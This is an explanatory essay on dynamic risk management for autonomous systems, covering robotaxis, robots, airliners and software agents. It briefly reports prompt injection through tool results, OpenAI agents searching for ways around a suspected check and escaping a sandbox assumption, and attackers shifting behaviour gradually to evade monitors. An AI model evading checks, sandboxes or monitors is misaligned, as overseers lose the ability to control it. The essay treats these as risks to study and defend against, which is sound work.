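Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 encounters, and 40 of them were of kinds that appear only once in the log. The probability that the next encounter is of a new kind is then about 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

To see why, we can remove one encounter from the log at random and treat it as the next to arrive. It is new to the remaining log only if its kind appears nowhere else, which is true of 40 encounters in 10,000. More formally, a kind that makes up a share q of all encounters is still unseen after n of them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so it adds q(1 − q)ⁿ to the chance that the next encounter is new. Its expected contribution to N₁/n is q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, which is nearly the same when q is small.

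At a probability of 0.4% per encounter, the chance of meeting at least one new kind over the next 1,000 encounters is about 98%. A fleet with this log should therefore expect to meet new kinds regularly and could plan how its cars will respond.

The estimate depends on how analysts sort encounters into kinds. If they label every arrangement of cones separately, many kinds will appear only once and the estimate will be high. If they label them all "roadworks", it will be much lower, although the cars face the same streets. The encounters also have to be independent. Seven Waymo cars drove into the same roadworks on one day, so the log would contain seven encounters of that kind. The estimate would then be too low, because a closure that happened only once would not count as rare.

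New situations can be harmless, so the estimate has to be multiplied by the probability that a new situation leads to harm. Trials like those in SAIL-ON could provide that probability. If an agent caused harm in 5% of trials with deliberately introduced novelties, the risk from new kinds of situation would be 0.004 × 0.05, or one harmful event in 5,000 encounters. This assumes that the evaluators' novelties are about as dangerous as real ones, which nobody can check until enough real ones have occurred.

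The 0.4% also holds only while the encounters come from the same source. In a city where trams share the road with cars, new kinds of encounter may turn up far more often at first, and testers can't estimate how much more often from the old log. They would have to start a new log there and count again.

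## Which properties of an environment make dynamic risk management feasible

An operator who starts a new log in a new city has to run the cars before the log is long enough to be useful. This is acceptable only if conditions in the city limit what can go wrong in the meantime. Whether dynamic risk management can work in an environment depends largely on nine properties of that environment. Six affect how well anyone can estimate the risk, and three affect whether a system can act usefully on the estimate.

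| Property | Gridworlds | Airliners | Simulated car | Robot arms | Unmapped ground | Robotaxis | Software agents on live networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *To estimate:* people can list the relevant situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Their frequencies stay stable | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Signs of danger are observable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
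| Failures are independent | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Outcomes are visible and frequent | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Nobody adapts to defeat the estimate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| *To act:* warnings come early enough | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| A safe fallback state exists | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
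| Harm is bounded or reversible | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |

These ratings are rough judgements, and "yes" means only that the property usually holds. For gridworlds and the simulated car, it often holds because a programmer designed them that way. A crash in a simulator is reversible, for example, because someone can restart the program.

### What an estimate needs

Listing the relevant situations is easiest where few variables matter. ACAS X needs only five variables to choose between a climb and a descent, whereas Waymo's cars had to deal with police traffic breaks, which many human drivers have never heard of. Even a list that covers nearly every encounter can miss most of the risk. Suppose a list covers 99.9% of encounters and one in a million of those causes harm, while one in a hundred of the remaining 0.1% does. The unlisted encounters then cause about 91% of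 all harm.

*Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023), a white paper published by the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS), discusses how the car safety standard ISO 21448 deals with this problem. The standard calls a scenario that reveals a weakness in the system a "triggering condition". Engineers must find such conditions and handle them, either in the design or by restricting where the system operates. They must then argue that the remaining unknown conditions are rare enough, but the standard gives no guidance on how rare they must be. Some triggering conditions are obvious, such as lighting that affects a camera, but Burton and McDermid consider complex combinations of surroundings and system states difficult or even impossible to predict.

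A complete list of states is not enough if the frequencies change. When the gridworld floor got wet, every state was still on the list, but the reported risk was far too low. Burton and McDermid regard past data as an unreliable guide when a system and its surroundings both keep changing. They cite a target of 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour from EU rules on automated driving. By the rule of three, supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without such an event. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would need about eight years, and both their software and the streets would change in that time.

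Burton and McDermid therefore want operators to also track leading indicators, measures that change before accidents become more common. For example, if human operators have to intervene more often, conditions may have changed. But people may recognise some of these indicators only after analysing what went wrong.

An estimator can use only the signs of danger that its sensors detect. A laser scanner cannot measure whether sand is soft, and a Waymo car drove into an intersection after traffic hid the officer who had stopped it. Schneider and colleagues note that learned perception is often so uncertain that reacting to every uncertain output would trigger countermeasures too often. One remedy is to combine the uncertainty over several moments, which works well for errors that vary from image to image. If each of ten images independently has a 20% chance of missing a pedestrian, all ten will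 miss her about once in ten million times. Combining images does not help if a parked van hides her in all of them.

Failures can also be linked across a fleet or group of agents. Burton and McDermid define a "systemic failure" as one that results from interactions among a system's parts or with its surroundings. In the San Francisco blackout, each Waymo car's request for help was reasonable, but together the requests overwhelmed the remote staff. Even a perfect estimate of one car's collision risk would not have predicted the overload.

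To check and improve a risk estimate, people need to see the outcomes, and harmful outcomes must be common enough to learn from. This is possible with robot arms because each run soon ends in a visible success or failure, but fatal robotaxi crashes are too rare. A lack of failure examples also limits what anyone can prove. Römer and colleagues explain that they could guarantee a limit on FIPER's missed failures only by assuming that such examples were available.

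Finally, an estimate can become outdated because someone is trying to defeat it. Unlike the weather a car drives in, an attacker changes tactics when a defence improves. In the simulated delivery tasks with safety rules, attacks through tool results succeeded far more often than attacks through user requests. An attacker who could choose would use tool results, so an average over all routes would understate the risk. The agent can also adapt, as when OpenAI's agents spent days looking for ways around a check they only suspected existed.

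### Kind and wicked environments

*The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) makes a related distinction for human judgement. It calls a learning environment "kind" if the setting where people acquire information closely matches the setting where they apply it, and "wicked" if it does not.

Hogarth introduced the terms "kind" and "wicked" for environments in a 2001 book. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked* quotes its examples, which include professional tennis as a kind environment and a hospital emergency room as a wicked one. A tennis player sees at once where the ball lands. Emergency doctors rarely find out how well their treatment worked, because their patients go home or move to another ward.

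The theory concerns human intuition, but its definition also fits an estimator trained on data, because distribution shift is a mismatch between learning and use. In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, Brooker (2019), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, applies the idea to the design of computer systems. He argues that even flawless operators will make errors in a wicked environment, because their experience does not include some of the risks. His example is Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the test that led to the Chernobyl accident and later asked how the operators should have compensated for design errors they did not know about. Brooker concludes that designers should make systems as kind as possible, though he accepts that this is hard in security, where attackers work to make them wicked.

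Commoncog argues that structure and kindness are separate properties. A robot arm in a family kitchen works in an open environment, but anyone can see within a minute whether the bowl is on the plate, so the arm's monitor can learn from its mistakes. A car in a well-mapped town works in a more structured environment, but if it brakes at every warning, it's hard to tell which warnings were justified. Hogarth suggested that people test their intuitions by asking how quickly and clearly they receive feedback, how much luck affects it, and whether their own actions distort it. An operator could ask the same questions about a log of risk estimates.

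In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argue that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. They add that subjective experience is not a reliable sign of accuracy. A risk estimator's confidence can also be unreliable, as when a robot's estimated confidence that the ground is firm rises while it approaches soft sand.

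### What acting on an estimate needs

A warning has to leave enough time for the response it triggers. Some cars drive themselves until they reach their limits, then alert a person to take over. Schneider and colleagues report doubts about this arrangement, because drivers may need more time to understand the situation than the car's perception can provide.

A system can sometimes gain time by responding early to a vague risk. Suppose parked vans hide pedestrians until a car is 20 metres away, and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At 15 metres per second, it needs almost 19 metres to stop, which leaves less than a tenth of a second to react. At 10 metres per second, it needs just over 8 metres, which leaves more than a second. The car can gain this time by slowing down before it can detect whether anyone is behind the vans.

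Software agents have an advantage here, because a monitor can check each command before it runs.

The fallback state must be safer than carrying on. *Real-time Safety Assessment of Dynamic Systems in Non-stationary Environments* (2023) gives the example of a crewed deep-sea submersible, where real-time assessment must recognise a catastrophic failure so that a self-rescue system can dump weight and save the crew. An airliner has no equivalent because it cannot stop in mid-air and can only climb, descend or turn. A fallback must also stay safe when many systems use it at once, and stopping at intersections did not meet this condition during the San Francisco blackout.

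If harm is bounded, a less precise estimate is good enough. Suppose a delivery robot's worst accident is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. The robot should stop when the probability of an accident exceeds 1%. A few thousand trials at that level of risk would produce dozens of accidents, so engineers could check the estimate. If an accident is a million times as bad as a stop, the threshold is one in a million, and the same number of trials at that level of risk would almost certainly produce no accidents.

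Reversible harm also lets people learn from mistakes. A backup can restore a file that an agent deleted, though it cannot undo a leak.

### Unknown ground, known options

On unmapped terrain, a system can manage risk even when it can't estimate it well. Nobody can list the shapes a cave robot will meet or say how often each occurs, and STEP's cost is not a calibrated probability. But the rocks usually stay where they are, and the robot can stop, look again and choose another route. If no people are present, the damage from a mistake is mostly limited to the robot.

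A rough risk estimate is enough when a robot can safely stop and look again. The estimate only has to indicate which patch of ground looks worse and where another look would help, and mistakes cause delays more often than accidents. A rough estimate is no longer enough when the robot reaches a slope too steep for it to stand still, or when people start moving around it, because it can no longer rely on stopping safely to look again.

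Engineers have a good model of how two airliners approach each other, but few safe manoeuvres remain near the ground. In the Washington collision, the aircraft were too low for TCAS to issue an instruction to climb or descend, so a better estimate of the risk would not have helped.

An agent with good options can thus tolerate some error in its risk estimate, but even a perfect estimate does not help an agent that has no safer option. In the gridworld with five cells beside a trap, the agent's risk at the first cell is exactly 41%, and knowing this does not reduce the risk if the agent has to pass all five.

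### Adding structure

Engineers can also change the environment, or the part of it that a system enters. The simplest way is to restrict the system's routes. Waymo kept its cars away from places where fast roads were likely to flood, and later took them off freeways. The company loses business this way, and some passengers will make the same trip in a car with a human driver. The risk of those trips does not appear in Waymo's figures.

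According to Burton and McDermid, regulators can limit a system's functions or surroundings until existing safety standards apply, require the manufacturer to show by other means that the system is equally safe, or prohibit it. How much restriction a system needs depends on its task. A system that warns drivers about speed limits is easier to assure than one that has to recognise pedestrians in a city.

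A map can record some situations that would otherwise surprise the agent, but it needs constant maintenance. Suppose one street in 1,000 changes each day, a typical trip covers 100 streets, and the operator updates the map once a week. More than a quarter of trips will then include at least one street that no longer matches the map. Daily updates would reduce the share to about 5%, but would require surveying the streets seven times as often.

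Fences keep out people and objects that the designers did not plan for. Burton and McDermid note that fully autonomous systems already exist in factories and on railways, where the surroundings are relatively controlled. However, people cannot easily share the space or work beside the machine. Isolating a software agent in a sandbox has a similar drawback, because the agent can't do real work with email or payment systems it can't access.

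Schneider and colleagues propose adding structure without a physical barrier, by using conditional certificates for tractors and balers that divide an unknown situation into variants engineers have foreseen. Preparing these variants takes extra engineering work, and any situation outside them still needs a cautious default.

Wrongly believing that an environment is structured can be more dangerous than having no structure, because people relax other protections when they trust a barrier. Suppose a factory robot has no fence and moves slowly. Someone comes within reach on one shift in 20, and 1% of these encounters cause an injury, so the risk is one injury in 2,000 shifts. The factory then builds a fence and runs the robot at full speed, at which half of all encounters cause an injury. This change makes the factory safer only if someone gets past the fence on fewer than one shift in 1,000.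 If the gate switch is unreliable and people get in on one shift in 100, the risk is ten times what it was without the fence.

The same thing happened at OpenAI, which gave its agents hacking tasks on the assumption that the sandbox isolated them. Engineers therefore need to monitor the barrier as well as the agent. Burton and McDermid recommend that operators watch for evidence against the assumptions in their safety case, such as new kinds of event or a change in how often known ones occur. The operators should decide in advance how large a deviation will trigger a review.

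### Limits without a full model

In *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, Manheim (2018) asks how people can limit a learned system they do not fully understand. Having a person approve every decision is rarely practical, because speed is a major reason for using such a system. Manheim instead considers limits within which the system can act freely.

Some limits come with a proof of safety. For instance, if every car obeys the distance rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, none will collide. Such a proof requires complete knowledge of how the system and its surroundings behave. A stock exchange's circuit breaker doesn't require this knowledge because it only restricts how far prices can move, but it is much weaker, and Manheim points out that some forms of market manipulation continue despite it.

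Manheim's "dynamic safety envelope" falls between these two. Software monitors the surroundings for signs of change, and people adjust the limits when conditions shift, so they only have to keep up with broader changes rather than individual decisions.

His example is a program that bans accounts for spreading automated propaganda and learns from live data. An attacker could create fake propaganda accounts to corrupt this learning so that the program bans people the attacker wants to silence. A second program looks for sudden changes in how the propaganda accounts behave. If it finds one, the system can stop itself or leave the suspicious data out of its training until someone reviews it. The reviewer can check whether the same change appears elsewhere, which would suggest a general trend rather than an attack.

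*Safe AI* (2022) explains that designers of safety envelopes usually divide the operating conditions into known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe areas, then try to enlarge the known safe area. It adds that the envelope needs continual adjustment as conditions, hazards and requirements change, and that people still know very little about how to construct one systematically. Manheim's proposal allows for adjustment by design, but he gives no procedure for choosing the limits.

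An attacker could also change behaviour too gradually for the software to detect. A detector that compares each day with the previous week might catch a sudden doubling in bans but miss an increase of 1% a day, which doubles the number in 70 days. Fixed limits help because an attacker can't shift them gradually. Manheim suggests, for example, preventing the program from suspending certain types of account without human review.

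People may also respond too late, so the envelope protects against fast harm only if the system has a fallback state in which it can stop or continue safely while it waits for a review. A forum can leave a suspicious account open for an hour until someone reviews it, which is too long for a car to wait in a motorway lane.

Manheim concedes that his approach is a stop-gap that would not make systems fully safe, and in 2018 he knew of no existing system of this kind. One advantage he sees is that an industry body or a regulator could set the limits instead of the company that runs the system. A regulator also set the limit in California's freeway ban on Waymo, but it acted after repeated incidents, not because software had detected a change.

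### Can runtime knowledge replace worst-case assumptions?

Schneider and colleagues, at Fraunhofer's institute in Kaiserslautern, believe that a system that monitors its own capabilities and surroundings often no longer has to assume the worst about them. They acknowledge that worst-case assumptions are still necessary where information is missing, and that nobody yet knows whether safety measures for learned components can be as effective as those for conventional software.

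Burton and McDermid are more cautious in the IKS white paper. They argue that systems that can change their own goals should not perform safety-related tasks in open environments, even if such systems are technically feasible, because nobody could be sure that the new goals would be appropriate. People already struggle to specify the original goals. Burton and McDermid call the difference between what people intend and what they specify the "semantic gap". For example, a passenger who asks a car to hurry doesn't want it to drive through roadworks, but someone has to translate that intention into rules that cover every kind of roadworks.

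Burton and McDermid also raise a problem for supervisory software that adjusts another system during operation. If engineers can define the conditions that call for an adjustment, they could build the main system to handle them, but if they can't, it is unclear how the supervisor would recognise those conditions. One answer is to base the supervisor on a fundamentally different model, so that it can detect problems the main system misses. For instance, the main system could be designed to be useful, while the supervisor restricts it whenever the risk is too high. Burton and McDermid accept that this may work for simple failures but doubt that it solves the problem for complex systems in uncertain environments.

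The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Burton and McDermid do not reject dynamic safety management. They think it may even be necessary in highly automated systems that nobody supervises closely. Schneider and colleagues mainly propose adjusting settings such as speed and distance, with a conventional safety mechanism as a last resort. Such adjustments do not change the system's goal, as when a car increases its following distance in fog.

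The boundary is less clear when a system changes how much risk it accepts. STEP gradually raises its risk tolerance when a cave robot is trapped, which may be sensible if the alternative is to lose the robot. If a robotaxi did the same when stuck behind a police car, its designers, passengers and regulators might all reject that decision.

The case for runtime knowledge is therefore stronger in environments where people have listed the important variants and the system can reliably tell which one it is in. DreamGuard raised false alarms more often in new test environments, and Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating it with data from each new setting. Until someone has recalibrated it, a low risk score is a poor reason to relax a limit. Engineers can avoid part of the problem by letting a system choose only among settings they have already checked. A baler that misjudges its tractor may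 still choose the wrong speed, but only from the speeds they have checked.
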